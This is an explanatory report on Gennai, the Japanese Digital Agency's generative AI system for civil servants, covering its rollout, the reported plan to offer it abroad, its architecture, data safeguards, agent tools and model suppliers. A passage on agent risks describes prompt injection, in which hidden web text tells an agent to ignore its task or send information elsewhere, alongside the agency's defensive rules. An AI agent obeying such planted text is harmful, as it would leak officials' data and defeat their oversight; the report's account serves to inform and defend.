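# Japan's Plan to Offer Its Government AI System Gennai to Other Countries

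## What is Gennai, and why did Japan build it?

Gennai (源内) is a generative AI system that Japan's Digital Agency built for the country's civil servants. Officials use it to draft and translate documents, search laws and parliamentary records, summarise files and question a chatbot. The agency's staff of about 1,200 began using it in May 2025. A year later, the agency started a trial for about 180,000 officials across all ministries. That same month, the press reported that Japan planned to market the system to foreign governments, mainly in Southeast Asia.

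Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or other material on request. Most of what Gennai does uses one type, the large language model, which is trained on an enormous body of text to reproduce patterns of language and generates its reply a small piece at a time. Such a model can summarise a law or draft a letter, but it can also produce false statements in fluent prose. Gennai itself is a website with a set of applications behind it that pass officials' requests to models made by various companies.

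The Digital Agency runs shared IT for the Japanese government. It opened in 2021, after the Covid-19 pandemic had shown how badly many public systems worked. Founding member Takashi Asanuma recalled in an interview for GovInsider's *Japan wants to ‘design’ its way out of bureaucracy* that he had watched outdated services harm the people who most needed them. The agency has since expanded the national digital ID and moved government systems to a shared cloud. Its staff includes career officials and part-time specialists from the private sector, and its first report on Gennai, *デジタル庁職員による生成AIの利用実績* (2025), counted the two groups separately. This mix of staff helps explain how the agency came to write its own software.

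Gennai runs on that shared cloud, the Government Cloud. The agency's Chief Cloud Officer, Yamamoto (2025), defined it in *ガバメントクラウドでの生成AI活用とガバナンス* as private companies' cloud services that meet the state's technical requirements, plus functions for governing their use. Government bodies can pick ready-made services from it without running a procurement each time. The providers are Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and, from fiscal 2026, SAKURA internet, whose service is the only one developed in Japan, according to the Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models*.

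### What an official sees

Digital Agency officials can open Gennai with one click from the staff portal, and single sign-on means they don't need to enter a second password. The top page leads to a list of applications. There were more than 40 by August 2026, when the agency described the system to a government panel on the civil service (*政府内における生成AI「源内」の活用について*, 2026).

Some of the applications would be useful in any office, such as those for chat, drafting, translation, transcription, image generation and help with spreadsheet formulas. Officials using the chat application also choose a model, and in August 2026 they could pick from one Amazon model and three Anthropic models. Other applications are useful only inside the Japanese bureaucracy. One, nicknamed Lawsy, researches a legal question and writes a report on it. Another searches past government answers in the Diet, Japan's parliament.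 Others help officials use the travel-expenses and electronic approval systems, and a proofreader applies the official style guide. The Digital Agency's *ガバメントAI源内の展開状況* (2026) also lists a converter for "god Excel", the mocking Japanese name for spreadsheets that look tidy on paper but are hard to analyze.

Gennai accepts information up to level 2 of the government's three confidentiality grades, although each ministry sets its own rules on what staff may enter. Being able to enter such information is the main practical difference from a public chatbot. When the Digital Agency surveyed 110 of its staff in the summer of 2025, some praised the system because they could give it internal documents. Others complained that its models were older than the ones they used privately.

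### The name

The English name is a contraction of "generative AI" and is pronounced "Gennai", according to the Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI*, the system's main English page. Apolitical, a network for public servants, adds that the name also honours Hiraga Gennai, an inventor and polymath of the Edo period (1603 to 1867). Apolitical wrote its case study with AI assistance, so its claim warrants some care, but the allusion is hard to miss in Japanese because the system's name uses the same two characters as the inventor's.

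The Digital Agency has spelled the system's name inconsistently in English. In December 2025, *Launch of PLaMo Translate for Use in the Government AI Project "Gennai"* used "Gennai". In March 2026, *Launch of Large-Scale Pilot Project of Government AI "GENNAI" targeting 180,000 Employees* used "GENNAI" in the headline and "Gennai" in the text. By July 2026, when the agency published a logo, it had settled on "GENAI", and its main page now lists the older announcements under that spelling too.

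### The government's reasons

The first reason is a shortage of workers. In its March 2026 announcement, the Digital Agency called AI "indispensable" for maintaining public services as the birth rate falls and the population ages. According to July 2026 slides from the government's AI Policy Promotion Office (2026), the working-age population outside Tokyo has shrunk by about a fifth in 30 years, or some 15 million people. Those figures cover the whole labour market. In August, the Digital Agency said the state is running short of civil servants in particular, while the public still expects good services.

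A closely related aim is to make administrative work better and faster. The Digital Agency lists complaints from the ministries that officials lose hours identifying the documents that a freedom-of-information request covers, cannot find what they need in their own manuals, rely on outside consultants, and sort public comments by hand. The draft Basic Energy Plan drew about 40,000 comments on nuclear power alone. According to Apolitical, officials must also answer questions that Diet members submit ahead of a sitting, and the answers must be accurate and consistent with earlier government positions. Deadlines are usually tight, and the work has long caused heavy overtime.

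One example of what the Digital Agency hopes to gain from AI is a survey analysis it did for the agriculture ministry. In 2025 the ministry asked rice growers about their production plans and received 8,095 replies. The ministry supplied more than 20 hypotheses, and the agency used AI to check them against the replies. The agency estimates that such work would take one official about two months by hand but takes about three days with AI. The estimate is not based on a timed comparison, and the agency's specialists did the work, so the example is weak evidence of what an ordinary official can do alone with Gennai.

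The third reason concerns the wider economy. The government cites an old Chinese saying, roughly "begin with Kai", which in modern Japanese means that whoever proposes a thing should be the first to do it. It argues that officials who use AI every day will understand it well enough to promote it in the industries they oversee, and that a visible public example will encourage private companies to invest. The AI Policy Promotion Office's July slides help explain the concern with investment by showing that capital spending by companies in Japan has stayed between 80 and 90 trillion yen a year for three decades. The Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI Official Logo Released* explains that the logo, a drop of ink spreading through paper, reflects the same idea. This is the hardest of the reasons to check, because companies had plenty of their own motives to invest in AI in 2026, and it is difficult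 to isolate the effect of a tool that only civil servants can use.

Finally, the government wants Gennai to help Japanese AI firms. On 2 December 2025 the Digital Agency invited companies to offer models developed in Japan for trial use. Its *ガバメントAIの取組について* (2026) sets out the terms. Firms would supply their models free of charge during fiscal 2026 (April 2026 to March 2027) and let the agency publish part of its evaluation. In return they could expect feedback from real administrative work and, if a model did well, paying customers later. The agency argued that such models fit Japanese vocabulary and respect Japanese culture and values. It signed contracts with five companies in May 2026. In August 2026, however, the chat application that officials open first still ran on American models, which is in some tension with the goal of helping Japanese firms.

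The government's case for Gennai widened over time from administrative needs to industrial and strategic policy. In its August 2025 report, the Digital Agency mainly cited the labour shortage and the need for a safe way to use AI in government. By March 2026 it had added private investment and stronger domestic AI as reasons. In July 2026 the Cabinet approved a second AI Basic Plan, which presents Gennai as an embodiment of "AI sovereignty", the ability to choose and run AI systems without depending too heavily on particular companies or models.

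The agency could have used commercial products for all of this, but it chose to write its own system. Apolitical traces that choice to workshops the agency had run for central government staff since 2023. The agency learned from them that AI needed considerable adjustment to fit real administrative settings, and that nobody could judge its usefulness in an environment that barred confidential material. The phrase "in-house" best describes the first year. For fiscal 2026, the agency drew on a supplementary budget of 4.4 billion yen and hired contractors, including NTT Data to develop and test the underlying system and KDDI to support users, as the Digital Agency reported in May 2026.

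### From one agency to every ministry

The Digital Agency opened Gennai to all its staff on 7 May 2025. Later that month, parliament passed the AI Act, a law to promote the development and use of AI. The agency's *ガバメントAI（源内）の取組* (2026) summarises the law's purpose as promoting innovation while dealing with risks. On 27 May, senior officials approved the Digital Society Promotion Council's *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン* (2025), a binding guideline on how ministries buy and use generative AI. It provides for a Chief AI Officer in each ministry.

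By the end of July, about 950 of the 1,200 staff had used Gennai at least once. The Digital Agency found that younger officials and the private-sector specialists used it heavily, while half of the officials at section-chief level had never used it. The agency nonetheless concluded that generative AI was essential for public administration. It briefed the other ministries in August and planned to extend the system to them from January 2026.

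On 19 December 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi gave ministers seven instructions at the third meeting of the government's AI Strategic Headquarters. The first was to make full use of Gennai inside Japan. More than 100,000 officials were to have access from May 2026, so that they could work more creatively and show the public the value of trustworthy AI. The Digital Agency's *今後のガバメントAI 源内 の展開* (2026) reprints all seven instructions. In the fourth, Takaichi asked ministers to develop AI services that solve social problems and to offer them around the world, but she did not name Gennai.

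Four days later, on 23 December, the Cabinet approved the first AI Basic Plan under the new act. The government promised to give staff at ministry headquarters prompt access to generative AI, and to work towards noticeably improving the quality of work for everyone in the central ministries, including regional branches. It also promised a mechanism to make senior officials and managers lead by using AI themselves, which was sensible given how few section chiefs at the Digital Agency had tried Gennai.

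Other ministries and agencies began using Gennai on a small scale in January 2026. The Digital Agency expected several hundred users in total at this stage, and later put the number of participating ministries and agencies at 19. It still described the coming large trial as optional for ministries. On 6 March it announced a trial for all ministries, from May 2026 to March 2027. The trial covers 180,000 people across 39 bodies, including all staff at ministry headquarters and some in regional offices. That is a little under a third of Japan's national civil servants, who number about 590,000 according to the Digital Agency's slides.

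Deployment had started before the trial officially opened. The agriculture and environment ministries and the National Police Agency were among the bodies that received Gennai in March, and others followed in April. On 29 May about 100,000 officials had access, roughly matching the prime minister's target. The remaining 80,000 or so, at the defence, education, health and economy ministries and elsewhere, were to get access from June.

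The Digital Agency kept adding to Gennai during the trial. According to its page on the system, on 10 July 2026 it first tried domestic models on a Japanese cloud, on 20 October it added tools for multi-step tasks, and on 30 October it added a prototype that drafts answers to Diet questions.

Full use is due to begin in fiscal 2027, and from then on each ministry that wants Gennai must pay for it from its own budget. But under the schedule the Digital Agency published in January, ministries were to request that money in the spring and summer of 2026, when the trial had barely begun.

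## What did Japan decide in May 2026 about offering Gennai abroad?

As far as public documents show, the Japanese government made no formal decision in May 2026 to sell or give Gennai to other countries. In early May, the *Yomiuri Shimbun*, Japan's largest daily, reported that Digital Minister Hisashi Matsumoto, who oversees the Digital Agency, planned to offer the system to governments in Southeast Asia. No Cabinet decision, budget or agency announcement for such a programme has come to light.

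The Yomiuri article is not readily available online in Japanese or English, so this account of it relies on Tech Jacks Solutions' *Japan's Gennai AI Platform Goes Nationwide and Eyes Southeast Asian Export Market* (2026), a one-minute brief published on 5 May on a website that covers AI regulation. According to the brief, Matsumoto announced plans to offer Gennai to Southeast Asian nations as a model for safe, government-managed AI deployment. The website gives no further details of the plan, such as the countries, price, seller, budget or starting date. It also doesn't say whether Matsumoto was giving a speech, an interview or a passing answer to reporters.

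Minister Matsumoto held press conferences on 28 April and 12 May, a week before and a week after the brief appeared. The Digital Agency's English pages for them, *Press Conference by Minister Matsumoto (April 28, 2026)* and *Press Conference by Minister Matsumoto (May 12, 2026)*, contain only a note directing readers to the Japanese version.

### How reliable is the report?

The brief's most easily checked claim is partly wrong. Tech Jacks Solutions, citing the Yomiuri, wrote that the Digital Agency had reportedly completed full deployment to about 100,000 officials by early May. The Digital Agency's *Launch of Large-Scale Pilot Project for "Government AI GENAI"* dates that stage to 29 May. Some ministries had started earlier, so the newspaper may have described a rollout in progress and the website may have reported it as finished. The website also warned that no official statement had confirmed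 the 100,000 figure, although it matched the prime minister's target.

The overseas plan is still credible despite these slips, because a national newspaper is unlikely to invent a minister's plan and an offer abroad would fit what Takaichi had asked of her ministers. But the exact wording deserves little weight, because the minister's words were relayed by a reporter and then a summariser, and translated from Japanese into English.

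Tech Jacks Solutions cites the law firm Hogan Lovells, which sees Gennai as part of Japan's preference for "soft law", meaning guidelines that the state can revise quickly, over binding rules like those in the European Union's AI Act. The website then concludes, in its own words and the most commercial language in the brief, that Japan is turning its way of governing AI into "an exportable product". But this conflates Japan's guidelines with Gennai itself. A country can copy the guidelines without running Gennai, or run Gennai under strict laws of its own.

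Matsumoto has spoken to an international audience about Gennai at least once, in a video message marking the release of the Digital Government Outlook, a publication on how governments use technology. According to the Digital Agency, he said that promoting trustworthy AI in government would be crucial for building international governance frameworks. In the agency's summary, Gennai is an example of good practice, and Matsumoto makes no offer to supply it.

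### A sale, a gift or aid?

Public sources do not show whether Matsumoto meant by "offer" a commercial sale, a free handover or a development project.

In May 2026, Gennai had neither a price nor a seller for foreign governments. Japan's own ministries do not start paying for it until fiscal 2027, so there was no domestic price to use as a guide. The Digital Agency, its contractors and the companies that own the models all have a part in Gennai, but nobody has said publicly which of them would sign a contract with a foreign ministry or respond when the system failed.

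The Digital Agency has published some of Gennai's code under licences that allow commercial use, so foreign governments can already download that code for free. In *Release of Government AI "GENAI" as Open Source Software (OSS)*, the agency argues that Japan will secure its position in global competition by spreading AI across its own regions, and it names local governments as the intended users. If Matsumoto meant a free offer, it would add something only if it included more than the published code, such as staff, training or the parts that the agency has held back.

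Aid is the third possibility, and Japan already has a channel for it called "offer-type cooperation", which is meant to solve a developing country's problems while also helping Japan's own economy. The foreign ministry made digitalisation a strategic field of this aid in 2024, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *デジタル関連産業のグローバル化に関する関係閣僚会議（第１回）* (2025), prepared for a June 2025 meeting of ministers on helping digital industries expand abroad. The ministry's example was Cambodia, where Japan would help set up a national data centre, manage land digitally and improve cybersecurity, using Japanese companies' services, products and know-how. Installing Gennai in a Southeast Asian ministry would fit this pattern well, but there is no sign that the foreign ministry has proposed it.

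If "as a model" is close to what Matsumoto said, it suggests that Japan would offer advice and cooperation more than a product for sale. This evidence is weak because it rests on three words of a translated summary.

### Policy before May 2026

Before the Yomiuri report, Japan had one line of policy on Gennai and another on exporting digital technology, and officials mostly kept them apart.

The export line is the older of the two. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications has a strategy for digital expansion overseas that runs to 2030, and it set out the goals in *デジタル分野における海外展開支援の取組*. Some are precise, such as having more than 20 countries adopt Japanese quantum encryption equipment by around 2030. Large language models are also a priority field, but the goal for them is less specific. Japan wants trustworthy models made by Japanese companies to be used more widely, in a range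 of settings. Gennai would have been poorly suited to that goal in 2026, because its main chat application ran on American models.

Government policy on Gennai focused on domestic use. In January 2026, the Digital Agency gave its advisory board a list of the government decisions behind the project. The list includes the economic package of 21 November 2025, in which the Cabinet promised to test AI in administrative work as a starting point for its spread through Japanese society. By March, the agency had defined its role as providing a shared platform for government, pooling knowledge, strengthening Japanese-made AI and supporting other ministries. That role did not include work with foreign governments.

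The two lines came closest in Takaichi's instructions of December 2025, which covered both the use of Gennai at home and AI services for the rest of the world. Matsumoto may have reasonably concluded that Gennai was one of those services, although Takaichi had not connected the two.

In January 2026, digital ministers from Japan and ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional organisation, agreed to work together on new AI models and related laws, Jiji Press reported in *Japan, ASEAN Agree to Cooperate on AI Development*. On 3 February, officials from several ministries met outside experts in a working group on digital policy and cybersecurity to discuss Japan's aims for 2030 and 2040. The Digital Agency released a summary of the meeting on 6 March, the same day it announced the large Gennai trial. According to MLex's *Japan charts course to nationwide AI-robotics transformation by 2040* (2026),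 the group singled out ASEAN as a potential market for Japanese know-how in digital transformation and in coping with an ageing society.

This is the best available evidence that the idea of a Southeast Asian market was circulating in Matsumoto's agency before he spoke about Gennai, but it does not show a plan for Gennai. Such know-how could equally mean consulting, care robots or hospital records, and the summary MLex describes covers a discussion between officials and experts, who could not commit the government to anything.

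### What followed

If the government had adopted Matsumoto's plan, it had several good chances to say so in the following months.

The first came on 20 May, when the digital policy headquarters of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party presented its yearly proposals. Japan FinTech Observer's *The LDP's "Digital Japan 2026" Policy Proposal* (2026) summarises them at length. It describes Gennai as a tool for chores that drive young officials out of the civil service, such as preparing parliamentary answers and arranging travel, and for reading the untidy Word and Excel files that businesses send to the state. The party also wanted Japan to become "strategically indispensable", so that the world's AI industry could not function without Japanese contributions. The newsletter lists data centres and electricity supply among these contributions, but not Gennai.

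On 28 May the Digital Agency issued slides on the trial, which was about to open. It promised to set a standard for the safe use of AI in government, wording similar to the "model" in the Yomiuri report. It also said the published code should benefit Japanese local governments and companies, but did not mention supplying Gennai to anyone abroad.

A week later, on 5 June, Matsumoto warned while defending a bill that Japan could become an "AI colony" if it failed to press ahead with development, according to *Japan could end up an 'AI colony' if it falls behind* (2026), a Reuters story in Tuoi Tre News. The warning is compatible with an export plan, since selling abroad is one way to build up an industry. But Southeast Asian governments could fairly ask of any Japanese offer whether Gennai would make them less dependent on foreign AI or just add Japan to the countries they depend on.

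The second AI Basic Plan, which the Cabinet approved on 14 July, ties Gennai to Japan's AI sovereignty. The passage the Digital Agency quoted in September applies this argument only to Japan, though other governments could use it too.

Later in July, *Japan courts India, Malaysia to escape US-China AI duopoly* (2026), a Kyodo report in the South China Morning Post, described a broader effort to promote Japanese AI companies abroad. Japan had agreed with India to hold regular talks about AI and to cooperate more closely on data centres and semiconductors. The investor SoftBank and the start-up Sakana AI attended similar talks with France in June. These efforts promoted companies, chips and data centres, which is different from exporting Gennai, a system written by civil servants for civil servants.

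Matsumoto travelled to the United States at the end of August. The Digital Agency's *Minister Matsumoto Visited the United States (Seattle and Los Angeles)* links the trip to its work on Government Cloud and government AI, and reports visits to large technology companies. He was visiting possible suppliers of such systems rather than governments that might adopt Gennai.

Like the May slides, the agency's September slides describe Gennai at length but don't mention offering it abroad. These omissions are not strong evidence that Japan had dropped the plan. The agency wrote the May slides to explain a trial in Japanese ministries and presented the September slides to a study group on AI in Japanese local government, and neither audience had much reason to ask about Southeast Asia. An export plan with funding and staff would more likely appear in a budget request or a joint statement with a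 partner country.

No such statement had appeared by early December 2026. Searches of English and Japanese news found no agreement with a foreign government on Gennai, no pilot abroad and no visit by a foreign delegation to study it. The autumn's news was about use within Japan, such as *AI App Aids Japan Govt Workers to Draft Parliamentary Answers* (2026), published on 2 November. Officials may have held talks in private, and seven months is a short time for one government to arrange to use another's software.

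## How does Gennai work?

Gennai has five layers: the website, the applications, the language models, collections of government documents, and the Government Cloud, which supplies the computing and storage. Some applications search the documents before they call a model. A foreign government that wanted to run Gennai would need each layer or its own substitute for it.

### The website and the applications

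According to the Digital Agency's *GENAI Web (AI Interface)*, the notes that accompany the website's code, the agency adapted the site from Generative AI Use Cases (GenU), a free program from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. GenU gives an organisation's staff ready-made pages for common tasks. AWS's *Generative AI Use Cases (GenU)* describes pages for proofreading, translating and reducing a web page to a clean article. Gennai offered all three functions in its first three months. By the Digital Agency's count, 305 of its staff tried proofreading in that time, 218 translation and 114 the web-page tool.

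The agency's additions mostly serve large organisations. Administrators can manage teams of users and the applications available in Gennai. They can also add new applications as "microservices", small independent programs that receive a request over the network and return a result. The Digital Agency's *GENAI AI Applications* therefore describes Gennai as two main systems, the website and the applications.

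These applications can run on different companies' computers. When the Digital Agency released some of Gennai's code in April 2026, it included a template for document-search applications on AWS, another for applications with their own language model on Microsoft Azure, and a legal research application on Google Cloud. An official could use all three through one website without knowing which company's computers each one runs on.

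The applications also differ in how the model is chosen. The Japanese-English translator uses PLaMo Translate, from the Japanese firm Preferred Networks. A second translator handles seven languages and lets officials choose the model, much as the chat application does.

Engineers call this arrangement loose coupling. Each part works behind a fixed interface, so developers can change or replace it without rewriting the rest. The Digital Agency made loose coupling a design principle to avoid dependence on any one product. Since July 2026, the government's AI sovereignty policy has extended this principle to data, computing, models and operations. Under the policy, Japan should be able to replace each of them and keep it running if a supplier cuts off service.

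Loose coupling also suits the agency because its own staff write most of the applications and can add one without waiting for a new version of the website.

Replacing a part can still be hard. A new model may respond differently to the same instructions, so developers would need to retest every application that used the old one. Separate programs also create more connections to secure. For example, an application has to verify that a request comes from the official whose identifier it carries. The agency plans to include a way to check this in the next version of its published code.

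### One legal question, step by step

Suppose an official needs to know whether a company must notify the state before it enlarges a chemical store. The official turns to Lawsy, the legal research application. Judging by the agency's descriptions of Lawsy and its general design for document search on the Government Cloud, the request would take roughly this path:

1. The official signs in through the staff portal, opens Lawsy from the list of applications and types the question in ordinary Japanese.
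2. The website sends the question to Lawsy, which runs as a separate program.
3. Lawsy searches current statutes for provisions that bear on the question. Search programs of this type can look for the same words, for similar meanings, or for both.
4. Lawsy sends the question to a language model together with the provisions it has found. The model generates a report from this material, with references to the law.
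5. The official opens the provisions, checks that they support the report, and corrects or discards it.

The third and fourth steps make up retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Without retrieval, a model answers from patterns it learned in training, which ended on some past date. If the Diet has since amended the law on chemical storage, the model may still fluently describe the old rule. Retrieval gives the model the current text, which the official can also use to check the answer.

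Gennai's legal search doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The search may find the main rule but miss an exception in another statute. The model may also misstate a provision that the search found correctly, or cite a real article that doesn't support the claim. An official who only confirms that the article exists would miss that last mistake.

The cloud provider does not catch such errors either. In his 2025 presentation, the Digital Agency's Chief Cloud Officer, Yamamoto, made the application responsible for checking the model's answers and controlling who can see which data. Every new application that searches internal files therefore needs its own safeguards, because a secure cloud would not stop a badly written application from showing one team's files to another.

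Several simpler applications use the same method. Three of them answer questions about the government's systems for travel expenses, equipment and electronic approvals. The Digital Agency listed the approvals tool as "EASY Help AI" in February 2026, but by May had given it the more accurate name "EASY question answering - RAG".

### General and administrative applications

The Digital Agency sorts Gennai's applications into general and administrative ones. It listed 25 working applications on 20 February 2026 and 31 on 29 May, and had more than 40 by August. The table gives a range of examples.

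| Application | Type | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk text classifier | General | Labels survey replies and helps staff count them |
| Spreadsheet row tool | General | Runs a model on up to 100,000 rows of text in Excel, one row at a time |
| Meeting records | General | Turns a Microsoft Teams conversation into a written record |
| Goal checker | General | Tests a draft work goal against five criteria, such as whether anyone can measure it |
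| Subsidy research | Administrative | Finds schemes in jGrants, a subsidy database, and sets out their conditions, amounts and deadlines |
| Usage search | Administrative | Finds how laws, Diet answers and advisory reports use a word or phrase |
| Policy history | Administrative | Traces how a law or policy developed, with sources and a level of confidence for its findings |
| Disclosure check | Administrative | Searches past rulings and analyses whether officials may withhold information under the disclosure law |

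Many administrative applications combine an ordinary function with government documents or rules. The general classifier sorts any large body of text. A tool for public comments also splits long submissions into individual opinions, labels them and returns an Excel file. The language model may do much the same work in both, but the public comment tool fits a procedure that ministries carry out regularly.

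Between May and July 2025, the ten most popular applications at the Digital Agency were all general tools. Chat came first with 717 users, followed by text drafting with 378 and summarising with 324. Lawsy did not make the top ten. The agency is small and technical, and the figures cover only the system's first three months, so the ranking may not hold for ministries that draft more legislation.

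The newer applications handle longer tasks. One on the Digital Agency's May list examines several PDF, Word, Excel or image files together, writes a report, and checks and revises its own work. Another helps officials find legal clauses that may be "analogue regulations", rules that require paper, physical inspection or someone's presence when a digital method might work.

Contractors are building some applications for individual ministries. NTT Data is working with the health ministry on three employment policy tasks: receiving employers' action plans, reviewing applications for certificates that recognise good employers, and handling enquiries about labour disputes. These applications depend heavily on Japanese law. A foreign ministry could copy the method, but it would need its own legal material and criteria.

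Language is a more basic limit for Southeast Asia. In May, the translator that let officials choose a model covered Japanese, English, Chinese, Korean, French, Spanish and German, but no Southeast Asian language. Some of the underlying models may handle Indonesian, Thai or Vietnamese well enough in the chat application, but the agency had not built a ready-made tool for those languages.

### The documents behind the answers

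Gennai's applications can draw on two kinds of material besides the models' training data. One is a ministry's own knowledge, such as its manuals for reviewing applications and article-by-article commentaries on laws. The other is a government-wide collection, which the agency has planned to fill with official gazettes, statutes, white papers, Diet minutes, and written questions from Diet members.

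Applications search these documents when an official makes a request. Staff can therefore add or correct a document without retraining a model, which is useful because a ministry may revise its guidance several times while using the same model.

The gazettes are the best-defined part of the shared collection. Japan promulgates its laws in the official gazette, which also carries public notices. The National Printing Bureau has a contract to supply issues from 3 May 1947, the day the postwar constitution took effect, to 28 February 2027. The contract also covers special issues and government procurement notices. The last issues will arrive a month before the large-scale trial ends.

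The agency has also hired the printing company TOPPAN to gather and prepare other material. TOPPAN's staff must obtain permission to use each source, convert scanned pages into text, clean up the result, and add details that help a search program identify a document. A date, for example, helps distinguish a current policy from one the government abandoned decades ago. Conversion errors could be harmful because a single wrong digit may point to a different article of a law.

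For fiscal 2026, the agency planned to collect an estimated 18 million pages or more, in 360,000 files with about 15.5 billion characters. No model in Gennai could process close to that much text in one request, so the quality of the search will largely determine what text the model receives.

A larger collection can make answers better or worse. A white paper from 1978 may help an official researching the history of a subsidy but mislead one checking today's rules. The agency expects the data to improve accuracy, but as of 2026 it had not finished the collection, and the size of any improvement was unknown.

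### How Gennai protects information

Gennai can handle information up to confidentiality level 2, but not level 3, the most sensitive grade. Level 2 broadly covers internal material that a ministry could probably withhold from a public-records request.

The cloud services that Gennai runs on have passed an assessment under ISMAP, Japan's security scheme for cloud services that government bodies use. Auditors check whether a provider has suitable controls and follows them. The assessment covers the provider's service, so it would not establish that Lawsy's answers are correct or that a particular application handles permissions properly.

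The Government Cloud also gives each system its own separate environment. Administrators prove their identity with Japan's national ID card and a second security device. The cloud encrypts stored data, and a designated manager controls access to the keys. Logs record who has used each environment, which helps staff investigate a breach.

The agency also protects data by keeping storage and model processing inside Japan and by contracting directly with the cloud companies under Japanese law. It bars model providers from using officials' requests or the answers to train or improve their models. Yamamoto said in November 2025 that the AI services available on the Government Cloud did not permanently store the data they received.

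These measures address the most common worry about public chatbots, that a company might keep a confidential document and use it to train a future model. They still require trust in the provider, because encryption protects a stored file but a model normally has to process readable text. Yamamoto said the agency wanted to explore technologies that would protect data without requiring trust in every party involved.

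Officials have their own duties under the Gennai Standards, rules that the agency published in October 2026 after working with Japan's AI Safety Institute. *政府職員18万人の生成AI「源内」、AIエージェント環境の提供を開始 安全ルール「源内基準」を公表*, an article by the editor of a Japanese news site, reports that officials must avoid AI services that their organisation has not approved, however convenient (春夏冬, 2026). They may use AI to look up a person only when their duties require it. They must not use it to infer beliefs that the person has not disclosed, predict the person's behaviour, or build a profile from several sources.

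The standards also divide responsibility among users, administrators and developers. Ministries monitor use and costs. At the Digital Agency, developers must keep test systems separate from the live system, limit each person's access, and maintain audit records that nobody can alter. Providers charge for the amount of text that goes into and comes out of a model. To limit costs, officials should keep their instructions short, leave out irrelevant documents and avoid using an unnecessarily powerful model.

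### From applications to agents

A ready-made application works well when the agency can predict the task, such as summarising a file. Reviewing a subsidy application is harder, because an official may need to read several forms, consult the ministry's criteria, search the web, check for a duplicate claim and draft a decision. Another ministry will do the same work differently. The agency concluded that it could not cover such tasks with ready-made applications alone, so it planned tools that would let officials automate their own procedures.

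The tools rely on AI agents. An agent uses a language model to select an action, such as opening a file or running a program. Software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which selects the next action. This continues until the task is finished or someone stops it. The agency expects agents in Gennai to take dozens or even hundreds of steps in sequence.

The Digital Agency announced two ways to use AI agents in Gennai. Agent Chat extends the ordinary chat application. An official describes a task, and the agent can consult files, search the web, analyse data and produce a finished document. Gennai Kobo, which the agency calls "GENAI Workbench" in English, gives an official a personal workspace for building working software and doing more extensive research. It can visit websites directly and run commands. The agency compares Agent Chat to Claude Cowork and Kobo to Claude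 Code, both made by the American company Anthropic.

By early December 2026, only Agent Chat had clearly launched. The agency began introducing it to ministries in stages on 20 October. The agency aimed to introduce Kobo by around December, but had not announced a launch on its English page as of 2 December.

### Turning know-how into a skill

An agent needs instructions on how an office does its work. Officials can supply these in a skill, a written procedure that includes the criteria, reference material, checks and exceptions for a task, and the format of the result. They don't have to write code, because they can explain the procedure in a chat and the AI helps turn it into a document in Markdown, a simple text format with marks for headings and lists.

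An official who has reviewed subsidy applications for ten years knows which figures to compare, which missing documents are minor problems, and when two applications look suspiciously alike. Her manual may contain only half of this. To make a skill, she would describe the order of the checks, attach the rules, explain the exceptions and specify what the final review should contain. She could then test it on old applications and correct the instructions where the agent went wrong.

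Her successor could run the skill after she moved to another post, which is useful in a bureaucracy that rotates its staff regularly. An official at another ministry could download it, replace the subsidy rules and adapt the rest. The agency describes this as turning tacit knowledge, which people have but haven't written down, into knowledge the whole government can use.

That may be optimistic. Experienced officials often recognise a problem before they can explain how, and a skill will contain only what they manage to put into words. Also, if the subsidy expert has always misunderstood one rule, sharing her skill would spread the mistake to every office that used it.

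The Digital Agency planned a marketplace where officials could share, rate and improve skills. In August it proposed 24 categories for the marketplace, from statistics and procurement to disaster response. One category covers the tools themselves, including templates for new skills and the security instructions that every skill should contain. The agency now uses the name Gennai Library for what appears to be the same service.

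The October announcement gave no launch date for the library. AiSeek's *源内の回答者71.7％が満足、週平均約1.83時間の短縮効果を推計* (2026), a machine-written news summary, reports that the agency plans to open it within fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027. An official could therefore make a skill in Agent Chat before the government had a common place to share it.

### The added risks of agents

An agent may act on an error several times before an official notices, whereas an error in a chatbot's answer usually has no effect until someone uses the answer. If each step had a 99% chance of being right and mistakes were independent, about 37% of 100-step tasks would finish without an error. Long tasks therefore need checks along the way, although the 37% figure isn't a forecast for Gennai, because real agents can notice and repair some mistakes.

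The standards require officials to review, approve, correct or stop the work at suitable points. They must not copy AI output into official documents without checking it. A badly worded request could cause Agent Chat to delete or overwrite something, so before it changes important files, officials should make a backup and limit which files it can access. They should inspect the result afterwards.

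Web access also exposes agents to prompt injection, in which hidden text on a page can instruct an agent to ignore its task or send information elsewhere. Kobo is riskier because it can visit any website and run code. The agency warns that compromised outside software could leak information, and that officials may be unable to trace a problem if they run something they don't understand. If anything abnormal happens, officials must stop the agent and report it.

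Officials can use Agent Chat once they have read a warning and agreed to its terms. To use Kobo, they must also meet a standard of AI literacy, for example by passing a test, and get an administrator's confirmation. The agency says, based on its own research, that the project is the first in the world to offer advanced agent tools to ordinary staff on this scale, about 180,000 people. The number who use Kobo could be much smaller because of the literacy requirement.

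日本時事新聞's *政府職員が自らAIエージェントを試作 デジタル庁が初のワークショップ、27組織34人参加* (2026) announced the agency's first agent-building workshop, on 17 November, for 34 officials from 27 organisations. They were to bring problems from their own work and build prototypes with about 20 technical advisers from 11 AI companies. The workshop would be a good way to find uses for agents, but with more than one adviser for every two participants, it would reveal little about whether officials could build them alone.

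## Which AI models does Gennai run on, and how far does it depend on foreign firms?

Officials using Gennai's chat application choose among American models, since every model on the Digital Agency's published lists for it comes from Anthropic or Amazon. A Japanese model handles translation between Japanese and English, a common task, and five Japanese companies have signed contracts to let ministries try others. The government nevertheless presents Gennai as an example of AI sovereignty, which it defines in a way that allows foreign suppliers.

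### The models officials could choose

The Digital Agency's May 2026 slides contain three dated lists for the chat application. The agency gave another count in its August briefing on the civil service.

| Date | From Amazon | From Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Nova Lite | Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| March 2026 | Nova Lite | Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
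| 29 May 2026 | Nova Lite | Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| August 2026 | One model | Three models |

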